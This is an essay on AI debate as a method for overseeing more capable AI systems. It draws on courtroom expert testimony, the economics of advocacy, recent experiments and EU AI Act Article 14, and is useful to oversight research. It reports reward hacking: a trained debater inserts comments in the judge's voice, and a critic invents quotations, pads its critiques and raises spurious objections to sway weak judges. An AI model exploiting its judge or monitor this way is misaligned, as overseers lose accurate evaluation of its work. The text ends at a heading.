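Even if no expert can grade an AI system's answers, a second system with a reason to find fault may expose its mistakes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Courts do something similar when jurors hear opposing experts on a subject they know little about. Lawyers and economists have argued for more than a century about how well this works.

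### How a debate runs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two AI debaters each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which debater gave the most true, useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins. The person might have chosen wrongly by deciding right after Alice's objection, so the debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the person's mind.

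The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every point for and against each destination. This is enough if each debater always picks the reply that most weakens the other's case. With perfect play, Alice can win only by naming the best destination at the start, because Bob would beat any other answer by naming a better one.

Irving and colleagues intended people to judge debates during training, after which the system could give its answer without a debate. An overseer who used debate to meet an oversight mandate would instead judge arguments about real scans or benefit claims, much as a juror judges a real case.

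### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below it. Bob needs a new lie for each detail, and Alice can finally show the judge one pixel of the photograph, which neither debater can fake.

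The claim may be false in other settings. An expert can say in one sentence that a drug does not harm the kidneys, while an opponent may need an hour of statistics to show that it does. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show where the claim holds. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Among other remedies, they suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and finding out which questions people can't judge.

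### What a weak judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for debate that uses three classes of problems from computer science. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can with a number's proposed prime factors. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains the other two classes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

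A judge limited to polynomial time who checks single answers can handle only problems in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with debate, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, provided that both debaters play perfectly. The proof uses a known theorem that turns every PSPACE problem into a game with a polynomial number of moves. A statement q is true exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

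In words, Alice has a first move x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob makes, she has a next move x₂, and so on until the judge H declares her the winner. The judge only has to look at one finished game and apply the rules, just as a beginner at the board game Go can see who won a match between two masters without understanding their moves.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If she says 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper, Bob points to the upper half, where the true figure is 75. She has to split that half, and Bob again picks the part where her count is wrong. After ten halvings she is left claiming that a single number, such as 1,003, is prime, and Bob points out that it is 17 × 59.

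The judge has added ten pairs of numbers and checked one multiplication, without counting any primes. A range of a million numbers would take only about 20 halvings. Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. The prime-number debate ends in a fact that the judge can check, but two debaters might narrow their dispute about a scan to one faint shadow and still leave the clinician unable to say whether it is a tumour. Many medical judgments also combine dozens of weak signs, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether following one line of argument gives the right answer in such cases.

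### How debate differs from a trial

Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for debate between AI systems, because experts in court explain details to judges and juries who don't know the field. They think learning when legal arguments lead to the truth would help people design these debates.

Irving and colleagues also list differences between AI debate and a trial. A lawyer has to defend her client, but a debater chooses what to argue for, and both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that each debater will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Still, a debater that has started with a wrong answer gains by persuading the judge of it. In their experiments, they also assign one debater to lie, to see whether honesty wins, which makes those tests more like a trial than the method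 itself is.

In AI debate, a debater needs to find only one flaw in the other side's case, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets a single line of argument stand for all the others, but a judge may find it hard to apply. If Alice exposes one of Bob's points as misleading, the judge may still believe him because he also made a moving one. The rule also works poorly for cases built from many weak pieces of evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece.

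Finally, a debater may argue that nobody can settle the question. A court must still reach a verdict, but a clinician who accepts this argument can order a biopsy. It is difficult to reward such admissions without letting debaters win every debate by claiming that nobody can know.

### Choosing between experts without their knowledge

In 1901 the American lawyer Learned Hand, later a famous judge, objected to the way courts use expert witnesses. He argued that jurors need experts because they lack expert knowledge, so they cannot tell which of two experts is right. Asking them to choose between experts is "setting the jury to decide, where doctors disagree" (quoted in Haack 2015, *The Expert Witness*). The overseer of a more capable AI system has the same problem, and a second system that contradicts the first does not obviously help her.

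Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, argues that judges and jurors can't weigh the science themselves, so they choose between experts by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He finds this disturbingly close to letting twelve people with no mathematical training vote on whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after hearing mathematicians on both sides, which nobody would accept. He calls the courts' choices "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that they give no adequate reason to think the chosen expert is right, and concludes that such verdicts often deny people what he calls intellectual due process. Saks (2023) similarly calls relying on an expert's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

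Irving and colleagues have a partial answer to Brewer. In one of their examples, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, has to name the first faulty step. The two then narrow the dispute until the judge only has to check whether one short conclusion follows from three statements, even if she doesn't know what all the words mean. She doesn't have to choose the expert who sounds better. However, Irving and colleagues ask whether people can do this reliably, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't.

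Two copies of one AI model have the same credentials, reputation and general manner, so a judge can't use these to choose between them. This removes some of the cues that Brewer distrusts, but also the legitimate information in them, such as the fact that one witness has treated a thousand patients and the other none.

Critics have also doubted that opposing lawyers bring out the truth. The American judge Jerome Frank, in his 1949 book *Courts on Trial*, contrasted a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory. He argued that lawyers trying to win will rattle honest witnesses and hide inconvenient facts. In a lecture published in 1975, the judge Marvin Frankel argued that the adversary system ranks truth too low, and proposed that lawyers have a duty to disclose important facts even when these hurt their clients. Both judges object mainly to advocates concealing facts, and economists have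 studied when an opponent will reveal what an advocate hides.

### When opposed advocates inform the judge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider parties who can hide information but cannot fake it. Suppose a company ran five tests of its scan-reading program and shows a hospital only the three that went well. A sophisticated buyer who knows there were five tests will assume the other two went badly, even if no rival company tells her so. An unsophisticated buyer will judge the program by the three results she sees and will be misled.

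According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition does not generally protect a judge from being misled, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a company withholds two bad tests, a rival that gains from every fact that hurts the company will show them to her. This is the best economic case for debate, because the judge can do well without much knowledge or strategic skill.

The case for debate depends on how the debaters get their answers. Suppose one has to argue that a patient has pneumonia and the other that she has heart failure, when she has a blood clot in her lung. The test result that points to the clot undermines both answers, so neither debater will mention it. A debater free to choose its answer would name the clot and win. An oversight procedure that assigns sides in advance would lose this advantage.

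*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for having two sides, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains. Finding evidence takes effort, and an employer often can't verify that effort and can pay only according to the final decision. Suppose a hospital is considering raising or lowering a standard dose. An investigator who looks for evidence for raising it has a 50% chance of finding some, and the same holds for lowering it. If he finds both kinds or neither, the hospital leaves the dose alone.

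If a single investigator searches for evidence on one side only, the dose changes 50% of the time. If he searches on both sides, it changes only when he finds exactly one kind of evidence, which also happens 50% of the time. The second search doubles his work without making a change more likely, so no payment that depends only on the decision will make him search on both sides. But if the hospital hires two advocates and pays each only when the dose moves in her direction, searching raises each one's chance of payment from zero to 25%. A payment of a little over four times the cost of searching is then enough to make both of them search.

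A training score that depends only on the judge's verdict gives an AI model an incentive similar to the one wages give a person. Opposed scores could make each debater search harder for evidence on its own side. A hospital that instructs an already trained model to argue first for a dose and then against it would not create that incentive, although it might still learn something from the second argument.

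Beniers and colleagues show that if two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may stop searching because she no longer expects to win. An employer can avoid this by having them search one after the other and adjusting the second advocate's reward to what the first has found, but the decision is then slower or based on less evidence.

Other economists compare hearing advocates with having the judge investigate. In a 1998 paper on arbitration, Hyun Song Shin found that hearing the two parties was better than investigating, even when the arbitrator's own information was, on average, as good as theirs. The advantage came from the arbitrator's power to decide which party has the burden of proof. This power is part of the procedure rather than the parties' arguments, and trials have several other procedural rules like it.

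### Disclosure

In many legal systems, each side must hand over certain evidence before trial. The rule exists because, as Haack notes, expert witnesses are unlikely to volunteer information that might damage the party that hired them. In Irving and colleagues' method, by contrast, the judge may see only the parts of the material that the debaters reveal.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a limited form of disclosure. People who had not read a story judged debates about it between people who had, and the software marked verbatim quotations so that debaters could not invent them. Judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% when they questioned a single expert. A law could similarly require that the overseer and both debaters receive the patient's record, the program's logs and its test history, and that every exact quotation be marked.

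Disclosure works well between copies of one model, and in one respect better than between people. A lawyer cannot read a hostile witness's mind, but Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its statements. They think this would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. However, if a patient's medical record omits kidney disease, neither copy will have that information.

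### Cross-examination

Haack recounts a 1995 rape trial in California in which cross-examination led an honest forensic witness to realise that she had switched the names on two DNA samples, an error her own checks had missed.

Cross-examination requires a witness who knows what happened. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory supervisor could not testify in place of the technician who had signed a blood-alcohol report. The technician was on unpaid leave, and the defence could not ask whether he had been removed for incompetence or dishonesty. Justice Kennedy dissented because a machine had run the test overnight when nobody was there. The same disagreement arises when software reads a scan. A second copy of the program can answer questions about the image, but it did not produce the original reading, and its account of how the first copy reached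 that reading may be a guess. An overseer would therefore need logs from the time of the reading.

Cross-examination by a copy of the same model can expose a slip, such as a misread label, because the model may answer differently when someone sends it back to the record. But neither copy will challenge a belief they share, such as an outdated guideline's claim that a dose is safe, so the overseer or a different model has to question it.

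### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after a debate a doctor is 70% sure that a proposed dose is safe. That level of certainty would be enough in most civil lawsuits, which usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but it would fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction. Irving and colleagues ask the judge only which debater did better, and a debater can win with a case that is too weak to act on.

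An oversight law could require the side defending the system's output to meet a stated standard, with a safe default, such as a second examination, if it fails. The standard should be higher where errors do more harm. This safeguard still works when the debaters are copies of the same system, because it binds only the judge. However, the doctor's 70% estimate may be too high if both copies have overlooked a danger that nobody else has mentioned to her.

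### Penalties for false statements

A witness who lies under oath risks prison. Vaccari (2023) describes why this threat matters. A decision-maker can rely on two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests when the consequences of misreporting are severe enough to deter it, but she can be less sure of them when the consequences are mild.

An AI model can't be imprisoned for perjury, but a trainer can lower a debater's score when the judge catches it lying. Irving and colleagues recommend instructing judges to penalize misleading statements even when the opponent's exposure of them doesn't settle the question. When both debaters are copies of the same model, training one not to lie also trains the other. But the penalty applies only to lies that someone discovers, and a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is not lying.

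Once the system is in use, a law would have to penalise the company instead, for example for giving the debaters false test results. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* argues that evidence can be useful even if it can be falsified. In his model, the cost of producing evidence depends on how a party behaved earlier. Detailed test logs fit this description, because a company that ran the tests can supply them cheaply, while one that skipped them has to fabricate thousands of consistent entries.

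### Admissibility

American courts also screen experts before the jury hears them. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court refused to admit evidence from an early lie-detector test because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for deciding whether scientific testimony is reliable. The factors it suggested include whether anyone has tested the technique, how often it errs and whether other scientists have reviewed it.

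Haack points out that the Court did not say what error rate is too high, and that later rulings left judges with wide discretion and little guidance. Judges usually aren't scientists either, so a judge screening evidence has much the same problem as the jury. The law professor Erica Beecher-Monas argues that many judges avoid the scientific question and apply rules of convenience, and so reject sound evidence and admit baseless evidence.

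Opposing argument can also become an excuse not to screen evidence. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to predict that a defendant facing the death penalty would be dangerous in future, although there was reason to believe such predictions were wrong more often than right. The Court reasoned that the defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call its own experts. By the same reasoning, a regulator might approve an unreliable diagnostic program because a second program would argue against it.

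An authority overseeing AI could screen models for reliability before any debate, using cases with known outcomes, so that no overseer has to assess reliability while making a decision. It could set a maximum error rate, which *Daubert* did not. If both debaters are copies of the same model, one test covers both. A model that failed on a type of case could not argue either side of such cases, and more debate would not make up for the failure.

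### Reasons and appeal

Judges who decide cases without a jury normally give reasons, which a higher court can review. An overseer could similarly record which statement decided the matter, so that another person could use the transcript to check whether the conclusion followed. Irving and colleagues suggest a related check, asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

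Appeals are a limited way to correct errors in disputes about expertise. Haack explains that the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that higher courts may overturn a trial judge's exclusion of an expert only for "abuse of discretion", a standard that is lenient toward the trial judge.

When two copies of the same model debate, the value of an appeal depends on who made the mistake. If the first overseer misunderstood a good argument, a second overseer may correct her. If neither copy raised the decisive point, a second hearing between them will probably leave it out again, so the appeal would need a different model or new evidence. An appeal also cannot help after a fatal dose.

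### A court-appointed expert

Courts in many European countries rely more on court-appointed experts. Haack describes the practice in Italy, where courts have drawn experts from an official register and treated them as assistants of the court instead of witnesses for a party. In an oversight procedure, the equivalent would be one independent adviser, human or AI, that examines the system's output and reports to the overseer.

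An adviser that works for neither side has no client to please. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 complaint that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount". This is even more true of AI models, which will argue either side on request at almost no cost. If both debaters are copies of one model, an adviser built on a different model may also notice errors that they both miss.

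American judges may appoint their own experts too. Haack's examples suggest that this does not solve the main problems, although Hand apparently thought it would. In the 1990s Judge Samuel Pointer appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused connective-tissue disease, and they reported in 1998 that there was no evidence of this. Despite his precautions, all four turned out to have some indirect connection to the parties, and one had solicited and received conference funding from a defendant company while serving on the panel. Another judge, Robert Jones, asked a cousin who was a medical scientist to help him choose his advisers, and later disregarded one adviser's opinion.

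A hospital would face similar difficulties. If it takes its adviser from the company that sold it the program, the adviser isn't independent. If it takes one from a competitor, that company may gain by finding fault, and its model may have learned from much of the same data. A single adviser also raises the problem that Dewatripont and Tirole identified, since nobody can easily see whether it searched for evidence on both sides.

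Italy's newer criminal procedure combines the two approaches. The court keeps its official expert, but each party may name its own expert, who can check the official expert's work and challenge it at trial. A hospital could do the same by asking an independent model, or a specialist at another hospital, to review the doses the clinician questions, and letting the original program reply. But if the program and the reviewer still disagree, the clinician is again in the position of Hand's jury, choosing between them, unless a rule tells her which opinion to follow or what to do when she can't decide.

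## Experiments on whether debate helps less expert judges

Learned Hand doubted that jurors could choose between experts without being experts themselves. Researchers can test whether the same doubt applies to AI by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They measure how often the judge answers correctly after a debate, and usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert or AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant typically has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than one who guesses.

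### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Most early experiments used stories from QuALITY, the reading test also used in the sandwiching experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with skilled human debaters than under consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that judges made many of their mistakes in those consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains with AI debaters, and the gains grew when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

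In the successful experiments, the debaters had the story and the judge did not, so debate may have helped mainly by pointing her to relevant passages. Zachary Kenton's 2024 study also tested AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw. With these judges, debate was not consistently more accurate than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. These results are more relevant to a clinician, who can open the patient's record but may not be able to interpret it.

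### Non-experts judging a stronger AI system

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text. The judges were 507 people recruited online for five experiments. The researchers wrote one true and one false statement for each of 100 narrow subjects in science and technology. For example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false alternative was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

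Each participant chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and they wrote at the same time so that neither could answer last. In the consultancy experiment, the same model argued for one statement over three rounds while the participant questioned it.

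| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 41 (51.25%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Right after | 39 (48.75%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did (34 of 80 against 23 of 92), but it moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it. It also raised their confidence more, which is a problem for oversight because they became no more accurate.

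### Why the judges started at or below half

The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements because of how Carro and colleagues built the test. They chose subjects that few people know and wrote each false statement to match the true one in length and detail. They also asked each participant beforehand about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and aimed for a sample in which about half had it wrong.

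People who held the wrong general beliefs tended to choose the false statements, because those statements fit their beliefs. In the debate group, the 45 people who began with the wrong belief picked the true statement 20% of the time, and the 47 who began with the right one picked it 62% of the time. The consultancy group started with higher accuracy partly because 48 of its 80 members held the right belief.

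Reading the debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong general belief, so they still chose the false statement more often than the true one. An overseer may be in a similar position if she learned an outdated rule that the system also follows.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing. If all 92 people had tossed a coin, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate did better than consultancy is also only suggestive. By a rough calculation from the published counts, chance alone would produce a gap in final accuracy as large as the observed 9 points about one time in four. The 19-point difference between the two groups' changes is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

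Two of the other experiments began with the same kind of debate, before participants discussed it with others. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all 324 people in the three experiments, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. I think a gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than the 16 points in the main result.

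In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, but this result gives little reason to expect that a clinician who hears a debate about one scan will judge the next one better.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

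The highest human accuracy came from combining judgments. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The groups existed only in the analysis, which reused people from the earlier experiments, so the result does not independently confirm that debate works. The gain is about the size expected from majority voting. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, so a panel is useful only if something else, such as a debate, has first raised its members' accuracy above 50%.

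In the experiment where two to four people discussed the debate together, talking it over did not make them more accurate. Accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. A hospital that asks a clinician to confer with colleagues may therefore get a more confident answer that is no better.

Confidence straight after a debate was a more useful sign of whether a judge was right. Carro and colleagues looked at everyone who judged alone or before a discussion among people. About 28% of them rated their confidence at 85 or more, and these judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

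### AI systems as judges

Using a weaker AI model as the judge would be much cheaper than using people, but the results are less encouraging. In the same study, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, although this drop could be due to chance. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven brought no reliable gain.

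Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn and could still be talked out of a right answer. When the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a right or a wrong general belief, debate pushed each group slightly further in the direction it already leaned. These judges may have been following the instruction to hold a belief instead of weighing the arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how people with real misconceptions behave.

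Part of debate's advantage in older experiments could come from making consultants defend false answers, which makes consultancy look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the AI system defend the solution it had produced. Debate still did better in most of their pairings of models. In those pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often.

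The same researchers later added a set of mathematics problems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), they conclude that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. Carro's human judges benefited from debate even though they were probably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were, so the threshold may not apply to people in the same way.

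### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

In the experiments described so far, the AI debaters were already trained models that followed instructions. Training a model to debate gives it many chances to discover what persuades the judge. An early attempt to do this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, with a model trained by debating itself.

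Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debate over a long training run. Reward hacking is learning to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, gave eight verdicts on whether her answer was right. Alice's score was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

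Without Bob, Alice's scores rose while her accuracy eventually fell. She began inserting comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

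The two-point gain is small. Alice's steady accuracy, which stayed near its peak with Bob in the game, is more valuable because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall. They need a method that doesn't lose much accuracy if they train for too long.

Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs he won almost every time by writing very long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but also kept him from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

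The problem was worse with a deliberately weakened judge. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although she also began writing in capital letters and accusing Bob. Some versions of Bob's instructions told him to be fair and confirm correct solutions, but this had no lasting effect. He was rewarded for defeating Alice, and he learned the same nitpicking either way. A hospital that buys an AI critic should therefore ask what the developer rewarded during training, because a prompt telling the critic to be balanced may have little effect.

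### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater may also face what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which she knows is wrong without being able to say where. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but no known method would let him find the factors in a reasonable time.

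Alice splits the possible divisors into two ranges and claims that neither contains an actual divisor. One claim is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has to choose a range to challenge, Alice splits that range in two, and they repeat this. He would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the divisor. The method depended on Bob being able to find the false claim. In the earlier debate about how many primes there are up to 1,024, he could always work out which half Alice had miscounted.

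Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but many arguments can't be checked so quickly. A company might defend a dose as safe with 200 statements about its trials, one of them false. A critic who knows from death rates that the dose is unsafe could still lose the debate because she can't point to the false statement.

The paper's remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks the part to examine next, and she gains if Bob's estimate for it is wrong. Suppose she offers ten parts, one of which is false. Bob can give each a probability of 90%. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know which part is false either, and his estimates already imply that about one is. If all ten were true, an honest Alice could pick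 any of them and show that 90% was too low.

The method requires that small changes in Bob's estimates not change the main claim from true to false, that the debaters play close to their best, and that someone can reliably judge the smallest claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game on questions about long texts, but neither side learned. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's reward was mostly at or below zero.

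Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and they do not regard it as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. Their models were very small, and their debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise, so they did not test whether the method solves that problem. But regulators still have no working example of prover-estimator debate to point to.

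### One reviewer and one system under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than one overseer only for biometric matches, and it never requires a second AI system. Usually, one person decides whether to accept one system's output. Zhang and colleagues observe that this arrangement has the structure of consultancy, which did not make people more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. If that result carries over to oversight under the Act, the usual arrangement has weaker evidence behind it than debate does.

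The comparison is closest when the system can argue for its output, as a chatbot can. A provider might add a chat window to its diagnostic program and present it as a way for clinicians to interpret the output correctly, as Article 14(4)(c) requires. The window may well help them understand what a score means. But the consultancy result gives no reason to think it would help them notice wrong scores, and suggests they would be more confident in their own conclusions.

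Many high-risk systems only produce a score or label, without arguing for it. Their overseers see no persuasive defence of a wrong answer, but they also have no debater to question, so the experiments are less informative about these systems.

A more serious difference is how often the consultant was wrong. In the experiments it had to defend a wrong answer about half the time, whereas a good diagnostic program might be wrong on 5 scans in 100. A clinician who always believed such a program would be right 95% of the time. The experiments are therefore evidence only about whether talking to a system helps a person tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the clinician must do to catch the 5 errors. They do not predict that overseers will be wrong half the time.

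Debate may not help a clinician enough. Suppose that after a debate she is very confident that the program has misread a scan, and that judges this confident are right 75% of the time, as in the study. That figure comes from questions where true and false statements were equally common. If the program misreads only 5 scans in 100, the chance that it has misread this one is about 14%, because three-quarters of the 5 misread scans is 3.75, a quarter of the 95 correctly read scans is 23.75, and 3.75 is about 14% of the total. She should not replace the program's reading with her own, but she may still have good reason to order a second examination if missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary recall.

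The participants also differed from the overseers required by Article 26. They were members of the public with no training in the subject, who spent a short time on one question and were told not to look anything up. A radiologist might question a consultant more sharply and could also order a test, and a benefits caseworker could telephone the claimant. These are reasons to expect overseers to do better than the participants, but the advantage would come from their training and outside evidence rather than from the exchange with the system.

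Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, and this weakens the case for debate more than the case against consultancy. A debater defending a true statement about supersonic flight could cite Concorde, which carried passengers. Two debaters arguing over a faint shadow on a scan may have no evidence as solid, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments could be much harder to spot where there is no objective answer. Debate may therefore help judges less on such questions. Consultancy failed even on questions that anyone could have answered with a few minutes in a library, so it seems unlikely to work better where nobody can look up the answer.

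## Whether the law allows AI systems to assist or carry out oversight

If a clinician can't tell when her scan-reading program is wrong, her hospital might buy a second AI system to help her check it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act neither requires nor mentions such a system. Whether the hospital may use one depends on how much of the clinician's work it takes over.

| What the checker does | What the clinician still does |
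|---|---|
| Explains the program's readings | Chooses which readings to review and judges them |
| Selects the readings she reviews | Judges those readings, but doesn't see the rest |
| Recommends accepting or rejecting a reading | Follows or refuses the recommendation |
| Accepts or rejects readings by itself | Supervises the checker, for example by reading its logs |

The first three rows are examples of AI-assisted oversight. In the fourth, one AI system oversees another. If the hospital adds another AI system to check the overseeing one, it has recursive oversight, a chain in which a person judges only at the end.

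In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) can effectively oversee a high-risk system. But it also calls for suitable "human-machine interface tools", Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, and Article 14(4)(c) refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available". The article doesn't exclude AI tools. As Nannini and colleagues point out, the legislators deliberately defined AI systems by function so that the Act would not depend on a particular technology. It would therefore be odd if an interface tool became unlawful because it contained a language model.

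### Help that leaves the decision to a person

An AI tool that explains outputs is the easiest case, because clause (c) comes close to providing for one. The tool must still be accurate enough to help. If it misstates what a score means, the clinician is less able to interpret the output correctly than she would be with only the score and the manual.

Letting the checker select which scans she reviews takes more of the oversight away from her, but it can help her correct many more errors. Suppose the program reads 10,000 scans a month and misreads 100 of them, and she has time to review 500. If she picks 500 at random, about 5 will be misread. If the checker picks the 500 most doubtful scans, perhaps 60 will be misread. If she recognises half the errors she sees, she corrects 30 instead of 2 or 3.

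However, nobody looks at the other 40 errors, and clause (d) requires that she can disregard or override the output "in any particular situation". One answer is that the provider only has to enable her to do this, so it is enough that she can open any of the 9,500 scans the checker passed over. That works for a reading that a doctor can correct next week, but less well for irreversible outputs such as chemotherapy doses, because the power to override a dose is little use if nobody looks at it until after the infusion. A cautious hospital would therefore keep every dose on the clinician's list and let the checker put the most doubtful ones first.

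Clause (b) supports letting a checker recommend a verdict. Its warning is aimed particularly at systems that advise human decision-makers, so the legislators expected people to use AI advice when making decisions. They required awareness of the danger instead of banning such advice. Advice about whether to trust another system's advice seems no different in principle.

How the checker presents its recommendation matters more than whether the recommendation is lawful. A clinician can check "Reject, because this shadow was half the size on last year's scan" against the earlier scan, but she can't test "Reject, 92% confident." Both would probably be lawful, but a bare confidence score could leave her approving whatever the checker recommends, and paragraph 1 requires effective oversight.

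Paragraph 5 limits AI help with overseeing facial recognition. Two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so an AI checker cannot replace either of them, even if it compares faces better than both. It could discard weak matches, because no one acts on those. If both people follow the checker's recommendation, they have arguably not confirmed the match separately.

### A checker that decides alone

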